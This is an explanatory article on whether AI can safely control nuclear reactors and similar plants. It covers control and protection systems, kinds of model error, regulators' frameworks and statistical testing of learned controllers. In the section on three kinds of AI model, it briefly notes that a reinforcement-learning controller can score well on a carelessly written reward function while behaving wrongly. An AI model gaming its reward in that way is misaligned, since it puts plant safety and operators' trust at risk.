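# Can AI be trusted to control nuclear reactors and other safety-critical plants?

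## How a plant is controlled, and what imprecision means there

A safety-critical plant is an industrial site whose failure can kill people, such as a nuclear reactor or a chemical works. For decades, automatic equipment has controlled such plants from moment to moment, following rules that engineers wrote down and could check. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from data, is another way to build that equipment. Learned programs can do jobs for which nobody has a good written rule, but their answers are approximate and occasionally badly wrong. Whether this makes them unsuitable depends on how they go wrong and on what else in the plant would catch the mistake.

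### Why a reactor leaves time to act

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons, and some of these split more nuclei. Engineers track this chain reaction with k, the ratio of the neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. Power holds steady when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. The reference page *Normal Operation* lists three main ways to adjust k in a pressurized water reactor, the most common type. Operators can move control rods, which absorb neutrons, in or out of the core. They can also change the concentration of boric acid, another absorber, in the cooling water, or change the temperature of the water entering the core.

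How fast the power climbs depends on how long a neutron lives before it causes the next fission or is lost. If that lifetime is *l* seconds, the number of neutrons grows as e^((k − 1)t/*l*). Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and these "prompt" neutrons live about a thousandth of a second or less. About 0.65% appear some 13 seconds later on average, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. A Canadian training text on nuceng.ca (2004) gives the average lifetime across both groups as 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 = 0.085 seconds, or 85 times the prompt lifetime.

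That small delayed fraction makes reactors controllable. In an example from lecture slides, also on nuceng.ca (2004), k rises by 0.0005. Over ten seconds, the power would multiply about 150 times with prompt neutrons alone, but with the delayed ones it rises 6%. The contrast is starker in the many reactors with shorter prompt lifetimes. For a k of 1.001, *Lecture 19 notes*, from a course at Brigham Young University, give a 117-fold rise without delayed neutrons and 1.2% with them.

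The averaging works only for small changes. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, the chain reaction grows on prompt neutrons alone, which engineers call prompt critical. In an example on an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training page, k is 1.012 and the neutron lifetime is 60 microseconds. The calculated power rises sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth of a second. No motor-driven rod can move fast enough to counter that rise, so designers limit how much any one control action, right or wrong, can add to k.

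Most power reactors also counteract changes in power without any control action. As power rises, the fuel and water heat up, which lowers k. Suppose that each extra percent of power lowers k by 0.0002 and that pulling a control rod out one step raises it by 0.0001. Pulling the rod out one step then raises power by about half a percent before it settles, provided the turbine takes the extra heat. This negative feedback is nearly absent at very low power, where fission barely warms the fuel and water. Power can then keep rising until heating begins, and safety depends on automatic shutdown and the operators.

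### The control loop, and the system that can overrule it

The control system keeps a plant at its set point, the value that operators want, in normal operation. It works in a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the set point, and an actuator such as a valve or a rod drive acts on the difference. In a real example from a training manual by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the controller calculates a target temperature for the cooling water from the pressure at the turbine. It then subtracts the measured temperature and moves the rods in or out, faster when the difference is larger.

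An industrial controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs a program and sets its outputs in a repeated cycle. Each command stays in effect until the next cycle updates it. The program often contains a PID rule, which computes each command from the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

The protection system is separate equipment that automatically shuts down, or "trips", the plant when a measurement crosses a set limit. The IAEA's guide to instrumentation and control requires that the protection system be able to override unsafe actions of the control system. If both send commands to the same device, the protection system's command takes priority, and any protective action that has begun must run to completion. Where the two systems share a sensor signal, designers must decouple them and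 hold the shared part to the protection system's standard. Otherwise, a sensor that reads low could cause the controller to raise the power and also prevent the trip. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

The control system is still constrained, because under the same guide its failures should never push the plant beyond the accidents that designers have already analysed. Needless trips also wear out equipment and can lead operators to disregard valid signals.

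Control and protection belong to a larger scheme, defence in depth, in which each level of safeguards comes into play if the one before it fails. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) counts five:

1. Sound construction and good control systems prevent abnormal operation.
2. Limitation and protection systems detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control.
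3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, handle the accidents that designers planned for.
4. Further equipment and procedures limit a severe accident in which the core melts.
5. Emergency teams on and off the site reduce the harm from a radioactive release.

The levels should be as independent as practicable. Software makes this harder to achieve because every redundant copy of a program can contain the same undiscovered error.

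Engineers measure the reliability of equipment that acts only when needed, such as a trip, by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on. For equipment that acts continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. The measures differ because, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a broken trip harms nobody until the plant needs it, whereas a dangerous failure in continuously acting equipment may lead straight to an accident.

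The two systems together determine the rate of accidents, which equals the rate of demands times the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, apply this formula to a system that vents gas to a flare. The protective function could fail in up to five of every 1,000 demands if there were two demands a year, but in only five of every 10,000 if there were 20. A controller that upsets the plant more often therefore needs a more reliable protective function to keep the accident rate the same.

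### Three kinds of AI model

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers such as sensor readings, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and outputs other numbers, such as a valve position. In the most familiar form of training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output over many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Engineers can then freeze the weights, so that the network in use is exactly the one they tested. They can also let the network keep learning in service. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, judges that assuring the safety of such a system is probably infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible future change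 is safe.

Reinforcement learning trains a program with a score instead of a list of right answers. The designer writes a reward function to calculate the score, which might add points for holding a temperature and deduct some for moving a valve hard. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to score higher. The result is often a neural network that turns readings into actions. This is one kind of learned controller, which gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that no engineer had considered. But it optimizes the score exactly as written, so a careless reward function can produce a controller that scores well while behaving wrongly.

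A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, usually with further training on examples and rewards so that it responds well to requests. It produces its answer piece by piece, and the answer can be an explanation for an operator or the code of a control program. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false output, which is called hallucination. Adelard considers hallucination generally impossible to eradicate and wants the surrounding system to detect and correct it.

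### Four things that people call imprecision

The complaint that AI is too imprecise to control a reactor can refer to at least four problems, and they don't all apply to the same models.

One kind of imprecision is *small approximation error*. A network that has learned a curve follows it closely but seldom exactly, so it may open a valve to 41% when 40% would be ideal. Every frozen neural network has this error to some degree. Ordinary sensors and valves are slightly inexact too, and plant designers already leave margins for them. Language models can also get a number slightly wrong, but when one writes a program, the more usual worry is a faulty instruction.

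Frozen networks and language models can both make *large errors on out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. Adelard expects surprises particularly where the data are thin, for instance when some other component has failed. A plant's records contain few serious faults, yet good control matters most during a fault. Errors can also occur on familiar inputs. Engineers test ordinary software at the edges of its input ranges and rely on predictable behaviour in between, but learned models have shown defects far from any edge that a tester would think to try.

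Giving different answers to the same question is mainly a problem with language models. They normally choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce two different programs. Users can turn the draw off, although small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic may still change the answer. A frozen neural network in a controller has no such draw. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) therefore treats conventional machine-learning models as close to deterministic software and puts language models in another class. This matters for approval because the NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) explains "predictable and repeatable" behaviour partly as the same inputs always producing the same outputs. A frozen network can meet that condition and still produce a wrong output, which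 it will repeat whenever it receives the same input. Real sensor readings almost never repeat to the last digit, so it also matters whether two nearly equal readings can produce very different commands.

The last kind of imprecision is *behaviour nobody specified*. For ordinary software, engineers write down what should happen for each input and check the program against it. Adelard observes that anyone who could fully specify a learned system's behaviour could probably build the system without AI. The training data or reward function serves as the specification instead, and any gaps in it carry over into a frozen network. A language model given a vague request fills in the missing details itself, and the person who asked may never notice that there was a choice to make.

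### A tank and two controllers

A simple example, a tank of liquid, shows which of these problems should worry a plant's owner most. Suppose the tank has a floor area of one square metre, so ten litres raise the level by a centimetre. A pump draws out 10 litres a second. The target level is 2 metres and the rim is at 3 metres. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and sets the inlet valve, which stays at that setting until the next reading. The controller sets the inflow to 10 litres a second, minus 0.1 litres a second for every centimetre the level is above the target, or plus 0.1 for every centimetre it is below.

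Controller A always lets in 2% more than the rule specifies. If it did not use the level and always aimed for 10 litres a second, the extra 0.2 litres a second would fill the spare metre in 83 minutes. Because the rule does use the level, it specifies less as the tank fills. The level settles some 2 centimetres above its target, where the rule specifies about 9.8 litres a second and the controller lets in 10. A PID rule, which takes account of accumulated error, would remove those 2 centimetres.

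Controller B follows the rule exactly, except that one command in 10,000 opens the valve fully and lets in 40 litres a second. The level then rises 3 centimetres a second, and the tank overflows after 33 seconds, well before the next reading. At 1,440 commands a day, that happens about once a week.

B looks far better by average error. Its one bad command is 300% too high, but averaged over 10,000 commands that is an error of 0.03%, against 2% for A. Anyone choosing by that measure would pick B, which floods the building. The main difficulty with learned controllers is that feedback corrects small errors in a stable loop, but a rare large error can do its damage before feedback acts, and it barely changes the usual measures of accuracy. Bye notes that AI engineers may speak of 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

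A faster loop would reduce the effect of a single wrong command. If B read the level every second, that command would add 3 centimetres before the next one, if correct, began to undo it. But a frozen network gives the same command whenever it gets the same readings. If a stuck level sensor and an odd combination of other readings produced the wrong command, they would produce it again a second later.

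The tank could also have a protection system, a separate high-level switch that closes the inlet. Such guards and monitors can help a great deal, but the risk still depends on how often they are needed. With one reading a minute, B would need the switch about 52 times a year. If the switch fails once in 1,000 demands, the tank overflows about every 19 years. If the controller needed the same switch only once in ten years, the tank would overflow once in 10,000 years.

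### Acting on the plant, or writing the program

AI can be used to control a plant in two ways. A learned controller can read the sensors and issue the commands itself. Alternatively, an AI such as a language model can write a control program in advance, which engineers check and test before freezing the version that passes. The PLC then runs that program with no AI in the loop.

The second way removes one kind of imprecision almost entirely, because only one program goes into the plant and it no longer matters that the model might have written a different one on another day. Controller B's problem remains, because a frozen program with a bug that opens the valve on one rare input is as dangerous as a network that does so. But people have time to look for the bug, and they can read a program's instructions in a way they can't read a network's weights. Adelard makes a similar point about AI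 in design and maintenance, where checking the output before use may be more feasible, but Bye warns that AI used in design could leave hidden faults for operators to deal with years later.

Direct control by AI is attractive for jobs that no written rule does well. Bye recalls a case in the chemical industry where a classic PID controller could not be used to control the level of a tank, but a machine-learning agent worked perfectly once trained.

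## Choosing the AI's role and learning what regulators require

Before examining the model, someone who must approve an AI system for a plant must settle how much authority the system will have and what will happen when it is wrong. A neural network that estimates a temperature for an engineer's report needs far less supporting evidence than the same network moving the control rods. Nuclear regulators base much of their thinking about AI on this difference, partly because there is no accepted way to measure the reliability of a model on its own.

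### How much authority, and what an error could do

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy. Informative systems present information and advisory systems recommend actions. Neither acts on the plant, and Adelard rates both as low risk. It rates systems with limited control, which can act within bounds, as medium risk, and fully autonomous systems, which act by themselves, as high risk.

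Autonomy is only part of the risk. An adviser that misleads operators in an emergency could do more harm than a controller on an unimportant pump. Adelard therefore adds a second grid, which combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with how hard the failure is to notice:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
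| **Failure undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional equipment or a human overseer would probably notice it immediately or soon after. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong output, which may go unnoticed until it begins to harm other parts of the plant.

Adelard leaves the AI's failure rate out of the grid because it may be very difficult to estimate, for instance on out-of-distribution inputs. This is a large omission, since the accident rate depends directly on how often the controller calls on the protection system. The grid can help an approver decide how much evidence to demand, but a "low" rating doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

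An applicant who places an AI system in the "no effect" column also has to show that it cannot interfere with safety functions, and indirect effects are easy to miss. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators, gives an example. An AI system studies maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and identifies work that the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often and causes more reactor trips, so the protection system has to act more often even though the AI controls no equipment.

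Adelard would introduce AI in four stages:

1. *Minimal safety risk.* AI predicts maintenance needs, draws attention to particular alarms or answers engineers' questions.
2. *Safety-related, but other equipment can contain the failures.* A controller works within hard limits, or a learned trip function has a conventional backup.
3. *Safety-related and hard to contain, but with tolerable consequences.* The plant might have a safe state to fall back on, and a simpler model that people can understand might veto the main model's decisions.
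4. *Safety-critical.* The applicant must show that using AI keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable, the general test in British safety regulation.

Systems in the last stage would probably come with restrictions, such as human supervision or a ban on the less understandable kinds of model. Adelard warns that restrictions tight enough to make the AI acceptable might remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

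The practical advice is to develop and try out assurance methods for systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy. Under Adelard's rough schedule, regulators would accept the first AI in low-integrity uses within one to five years and in critical systems in three to ten. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the preparatory phase.

### Where in the plant the AI works

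Bye sorts the same systems by location. The inner loop is the control system, and the safety loop around it is the protection system. A wider loop includes the control room and its operators. Offline work, such as maintenance planning and design, is outside all three loops because it does not change the plant in real time.

For the inner loop, Bye starts from the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Engineers can limit a learned controller to a few inputs and outputs and test it for that exact job, which Bye thinks answers the first two questions. Backup safety systems deal with the consequences.

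This works best for very small controllers. If a controller reads one level sensor with 1,000 distinguishable values, engineers can test every value. With six such sensors there are 1,000⁶ combinations, or a billion billion, so engineers can test only a sample. Confinement still limits the damage, because the controller can reach only the equipment that engineers connect to it. But it is much harder to establish how likely a bad command is, so the safety argument has to rely more on the backup.

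Bye thinks the safety loop is not ready for AI. Its designers rely on diverse equipment, analog backups and formal methods, and the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital technology in it. The only role Bye leaves open for AI there is working alongside a conventional safety system, as long as the safety claim rests on the conventional system.

In the control room, AI could filter the many alarms that follow a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis or guide operators through a procedure. These advisory uses can be riskier than their low position on the autonomy scale suggests. Operators may trust a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and they have little time to check it during a fault.

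Offline users do have that time. The risk is that a tool's use changes without anyone treating it as a change. In Bye's example, a language model that searches reports of past events for engineers raises no particular regulatory concern. If someone connects the same tool to the control room to give operators live advice, it becomes part of the control loop and needs the corresponding scrutiny.

### Four cases

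Adelard discusses systems similar to the four below but does not rate each one. The table rates them on Adelard's two scales, and these ratings are a matter of judgement.

| System | Autonomy | Effect of an error on safety functions | Would anyone notice? | Rating for consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | Informative: low | None directly | Often not | Low |
| Learned level controller with hard limits | Limited control: medium | Minor | Usually | Low |
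| Learned trip function with a conventional backup | Limited control: medium | Minor | Not if it fails to trip | Medium |
| The same trip function without a backup | Fully autonomous: high | Significant | Not if it fails to trip | High |
| AI that writes PLC code | Advisory: low | Depends on the program | Depends on the checks | Low to high |

The document assistant stays at "low" only while people check its answers against the original documents. If an engineer asks it for a relief valve's opening pressure and enters the answer without checking, a plausible but wrong number could end up in a safety function.

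A level controller's mistakes usually show up quickly because a separate sensor can detect the change in level, but an operator may still not have time to respond. In the earlier tank example, the wrong command floods the building in 33 seconds, so an alarm that brings an operator two minutes later is no help. Adelard's definition of "detectable" does not settle whether detection is fast enough. Time is central to Lee and White's grid, which sets the significance of a failure against the AI's autonomy. Where failure matters, they separate systems whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from systems where verification may take too long. In systems of the second kind, either the AI must work properly or something more robust must catch the failure.

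A false trip is obvious because the plant stops, but a fault that would prevent a trip stays hidden until the plant needs one. The backup makes the difference between medium and high in the table, so most of the safety argument would concern the backup. The learned function might still add earlier warning of some faults, with the conventional trip in place behind it.

An approver should not rely on the autonomy scale alone. The code writer scores "low" because it never touches the plant, yet the program it writes might control a cooling pump or the shutdown. Lee and White put AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems among the uses where failure could significantly affect safety. If several reactors run the same program, an error that checkers miss could become a common-cause failure. Adelard lists AI that produces design material under its lowest-risk stage, but warns that the impact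 could be significant if nobody checks and verifies the output.

US nuclear plants today use AI mostly as a document assistant, which is at the cautious end of both scales. Bye reports that the industry has used language models quite extensively over the last couple of years to search and sort reports of operating experience. Machine learning in maintenance goes back further, to the 1990s, when researchers at the Halden Project in Norway began applying an early form of it to signal validation and instrument calibration. Examples inside the control loop are much scarcer. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds few AI systems in operational use anywhere in the nuclear industry, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

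### Principles and standards

The joint paper by Lee and White, from September 2024, has no legal force, and it warns that acceptance by one country's regulator does not commit the others. Its principles are still a fair guide to what regulators will tell an applicant. Designers should choose the simplest technology that does the job, which is sometimes not AI. They should place conventional limits on what the AI can receive and send, so that people can trust the whole system without having to trust the model itself. If AI removes a worker from a dangerous task, such as handling radioactive material in a sealed glove box, the reduced exposure may outweigh a small risk that the AI damages the box.

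In the 2024 paper, the regulators said they knew of no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also thought most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. Research since then has not solved the problem. ONR's summary of the work it commissioned from Adelard is that researchers have found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR is more hopeful about whole systems, and sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

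The lack of a failure probability matters because IEC 61508, the main cross-industry standard for safety electronics, demands more rigour for a safety function the more rarely that function is allowed to fail. An applicant who can't estimate a neural network's failure rate can't easily show that the network meets its target failure rate, although a conventional guard around the network can have its own target. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, has written guidance on AI in functional safety that draws heavily on IEC 61508, and ONR used that guidance in its workshops.

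Nuclear plants have their own software standards, including IEC 60880 and the American IEEE 7-4.3.2. Lee and White suggest them as a starting point for AI. Both standards also cover the tools engineers use to produce safety software, so they are relevant to AI that writes PLC code, but neither was written with AI in mind. For a case that no standard fits, such as an AI adviser in a control room, Lee and White recommend a gap analysis, which means listing the standards that would normally apply, identifying where the AI makes them unworkable, and finding another way to control the risk at each of those points.

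Standards written for AI have not yet filled the gaps. Adelard's companion report lists ISO/IEC 5469, a 2024 document on functional safety and AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how organizations manage AI. But in its route map, Adelard concludes that AI standards are too immature to be a solid foundation for assessing a system in service.

British policy on safety software requires an applicant to demonstrate excellence in producing the system and to supply an independent assessment of the finished product. According to Adelard's companion report, both requirements are hard to meet with AI. Developers have no settled good practice to follow, and even if they had one, following it would not remove faults step by step as it does in ordinary software. Independent assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it from the outside.

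Rules from outside the nuclear industry apply too. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, and requires that people be able to oversee it. Bye asks whether people can oversee an AI without insight into what it is doing. In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. One of its principles is to build in oversight and fail-safe measures.

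### What regulators learned from trial cases

ONR has tested how these principles work in practice through "sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for approval. Its latest round ended in March 2026 and used mock safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The mock cases made three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

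In one proposed system, an AI sorts radiographs of welds into cleared and defective. A human radiographer then reviews every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. The dangerous error is a missed defect, which in Adelard's terms is hard to detect, because the AI puts the image with the cleared ones, which people seldom look at.

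Another system picks out particular items of radioactive waste, which workers now identify by eye. The existing process sends nothing to the wrong place. The AI detects about 80% of the items, and its developers want it to match the existing record while working faster. A conventional gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies. As described, this check would expose an item picked out by mistake, but not necessarily one that the AI overlooked, so the safety case would have to explain how overlooked items would be caught.

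ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would conflict with existing regulation. This is encouraging for AI that classifies images, though ONR stresses that it isn't a formal regulatory position. We can infer little from it about AI controllers, because both proposals use frozen models that perform one narrow task, with other steps in the work to limit the harm from a mistake.

*International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* covers a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran the project with regulators and technical bodies from seven countries, including the United States, France and Japan. Participants wanted the AI to give reasons that an auditor could check, but concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that the safety case would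 still have to rest on defence in depth. They also wanted evidence that the training data are representative, not just plentiful.

### The American rules

The NRC's web pages now call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", so a reader who searches them for "AI" may miss some of the material. On one such page, updated in November 2026, the NRC describes the existing regulations as generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. It bases this judgement on an October 2024 study by the Southwest Research Institute that examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The guides describe ways of complying that the NRC finds acceptable.

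The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains the eight categories:

- *Manual actions.* Guides assume that a person does something that AI could do instead.
- *Special computations.* Guides offer too little help in judging calculations that use machine learning.
- *Testing before start-up.* AI in a safety system may need additional tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe behaviour.
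- *Habitable control rooms.* Guides on clean air and low radiation for operators might need to concentrate on protecting equipment if a plant runs without people.
- *Periodic testing and monitoring.* Guides assume that people carry out these checks. This category affects more guides than any other.
- *Safety-related software.* Existing guides suit AI as they suit other software, but may need a supplement.
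- *Radiation safety.* Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals, and companies may want language models to take on part of that work.
- *Training and human factors.* Nobody has settled whether operators should train only on the controls they still use, or whether an AI system needs a switch that hands control back to them.

The regulations themselves contain fewer obstacles, because most of them require a result without specifying who or what must achieve it. Two exceptions are the rules for calculating emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal, which call for physics-based models, so a purely data-driven model would not satisfy them.

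"Generally sufficient" is therefore accurate in a limited sense. Few US rules forbid AI, but an applicant can't look up how much evidence would be enough. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged on behalf of NRC staff that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. The institute had recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and checking AI predictions. The staff group preferred to write guidance topic by topic, as real uses appeared. Its least favoured options included new regulations and reliance on industry's AI standards. In the meantime, Dennis advised applicants to talk to the NRC early and share drafts.

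Broader changes to reactor licensing may affect AI more than any of this. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors of any technology. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes it as the agency's first new licensing framework since 1989. The rules give designers more flexibility in how they build and run a plant if they can support their choices with risk analysis. An NRC official expects design approvals within 18 months.

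Part 57 would go further for microreactors, which are very small reactors, and for other reactors with a similarly low potential for radioactive release. According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57* (May 2026), applicants could include remote or autonomous operation in their designs, and staffing and qualification rules would reflect the smaller role of operators. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the 2025 executive order that also prompted Part 57.

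That October rule lets companies support a licence application with data from the US energy and defence departments' reactor demonstrations. If one of those reactors used a learned controller, its records could presumably help the next applicant. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project's safety independently.

### The dispute over speed and small crews

Microreactor developers need small crews because each plant has little electricity revenue to cover wages. A week has 168 hours, so a single post staffed around the clock takes about five employees. That is one employee for every 200 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but one for every megawatt at a five-megawatt reactor. Several such posts could make a small plant unaffordable, so developers want automation, remote supervision of several sites, or both.

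Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, argued that the drive for faster licensing is weakening safety review. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that President Trump's order for 18-month approvals drew criticism that the administration was reducing the NRC's independence. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, disagrees, saying that the old rules date from a time when engineers knew less and had weaker tools for analysing safety, and that the agency is removing friction that no longer serves a purpose.

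The proposed Part 57 would admit only reactors whose accidents could do limited harm, and a smaller possible release is a good reason to require less. But it would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections, accept industry quality-assurance programmes in place of the NRC's established criteria, and allow more changes to a plant without a licence amendment. Each of these may be defensible for a simple reactor with written control rules. They seem harder to defend for a reactor with a learned controller, because people on site, inspectors and formal review of changes are three of the ways someone might discover that the controller is behaving incorrectly.

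Changes made without an amendment need particular care. According to Adelard's companion report, retraining a model to correct one error may change its behaviour for every input, including those it used to handle well. A software update that looks minor can therefore amount to a new controller. An approver could reasonably require a review of any retraining, even if the plant has more freedom to change its pumps and valves.

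Lee and White note that designers may be able to achieve autonomous operation without AI. A small reactor with strong natural feedback, for example, might run for long periods on fixed rules and a conventional automatic shutdown system. The benefits of small crews therefore don't by themselves justify learned controllers.

Bye would judge whether a plant can be fully autonomous by how bad the worst case could be, which depends partly on the plant's location. A nuclear battery in a satellite or a reactor at a remote underground site might qualify, while ordinary industrial plants will probably still need some human oversight. Part 57 would allow reactors within population centres, so a developer could not count on distance to limit the harm. The developer would have to base the argument for full autonomy on the small amount of radioactive material, the reactor's physics and protection that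 works without the AI.

The NRC aims to approve designs within 18 months, but Adelard expects the methods for justifying critical AI systems to take three to ten years. A developer who wants a licence soon therefore has good reason to keep AI out of the safety argument by confining it to advice or to a control task that a conventional protection system can overrule.

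## Freezing the controller and testing it

Even when a conventional protection system can overrule a learned controller, the approver needs to know how often the controller will fail, because each failure may require the protection system to act. The most direct way to find out is to run the controller through many realistic situations and count the failures. Engineers freeze the controller before testing it because the count applies only to the version they tested.

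### What has to stay fixed

The nuclear industry already has this problem with ordinary software. ONR (2024) inspected the testing of the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in England. Framatome, the system's supplier, was testing version V1 in Germany, but the site would effectively receive V2. Engineers can rely on a V1 test result for V2 only if they show that their changes could not have affected it. Otherwise, they must repeat the test. They can often trace which parts of an ordinary program use the changed lines, but they can't do this for a neural network, because retraining can affect its response to every input.

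A controller that keeps learning in service can adapt as conditions in the plant slowly change, an advantage Adelard acknowledges. But it has no final version, and each time it adjusts its weights, the earlier test results no longer describe the controller in use. A practical compromise is to collect data in service, retrain a copy away from the plant, freeze and test the copy, and only then install it.

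Approval has to cover the data pipeline and the calibration of the sensors as well as the frozen weights, because they also affect each command. The pipeline converts the units of each reading, smooths out noise and fills in missing values before the reading reaches the network. In the earlier tank example, suppose a technician replaces a level sensor that covers 0 to 3 metres with one that covers 0 to 4, and nobody updates the conversion. The pipeline now turns a true level of 2 metres into 1.5. The controller holds the converted reading at 2 metres, so the real level settles at 2.67, a third of a metre below the rim, even though the weights haven't changed. The same error would affect a controller that follows a written rule, but an engineer can work out the effect from the rule.

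The freeze also has to cover the numerical library, the code that does the network's arithmetic, and the hardware that runs it. A different library or processor may round numbers differently. This usually has a negligible effect on a valve position, but a trip function's output is either yes or no, and a difference in the last digit can change it in a borderline case. Engineers sometimes store the weights with fewer digits so that a network fits on a small industrial computer. That changes the outputs more, so they should test the compressed version.

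A British study group gave similar advice about compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Its 1990s report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, says it may be better to keep an old compiler whose defects engineers know than to adopt a new one. The report also lists the records that developers need to manage, including specifications, reasons for design decisions, source and machine code, test data and results. For a learned controller, they would also need to manage the training data, reward function and training settings. The study group advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because they can behave unpredictably and their recommendations are hard to validate.

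### Retrained controllers and ageing plants

Adelard notes that further training on data from operation may make a controller less likely to fail on out-of-distribution inputs, but it is hard to show that retraining has done so without causing damage elsewhere. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the record from before the fix contains no information about that harm. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last change.

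For a retrained network, this means repeating the whole statistical test. Engineers can reuse evidence about things that haven't changed, such as the simulator, the conventional guard and the analysis of what could go wrong in the plant. They should also rerun the old test cases, which is called regression testing, because a new failure on an old case is a clear warning. But passing them is weak evidence if the developers used those cases in the retraining, because the network may have learned those specific cases. The statistical test therefore needs freshly drawn cases.

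A frozen controller stays the same while the plant around it ages. Sensors drift, deposits narrow pipes and valves begin to leak. A valve that used to pass 20 litres a second when half open may pass only 17 after some years, and a network that learned the old relationship will open it too little. Feedback will correct much of this, as it did for controller A in the tank. The bigger danger is that the readings gradually reach combinations the tests never covered.

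Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed when software carried over from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was not designed for. An approval for a learned controller could therefore state the range of plant conditions that the tests covered and require new tests if the plant moves outside that range.

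### How many tests are enough

Suppose a learned trip function fails on a fraction p of demands. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a function that is only just bad enough to reject to have little chance of passing. If C is the confidence required, that chance should be 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of failure-free tests:

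n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.01), or about −4.6. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of tests required is roughly 4.6 divided by p. Demonstrating a value of p ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests needed with no failures | Time at one test a minute | Tests needed with one failure |
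|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 3.2 days | 6,636 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 32 days | about 66,400 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 8.8 years | about 6.6 million |

The 99% is the test's minimum chance of detecting a function that fails once in 1,000 demands or more often. Such a function has at most a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without a failure.

The last column follows from the same reasoning. A function that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 1% chance of no failures in 46,050 tests, but a 5.6% chance of at most one. A tester who sees one failure therefore has about 94% confidence that the function fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and has to continue to about 66,400 tests, with no further failures, to reach 99%.

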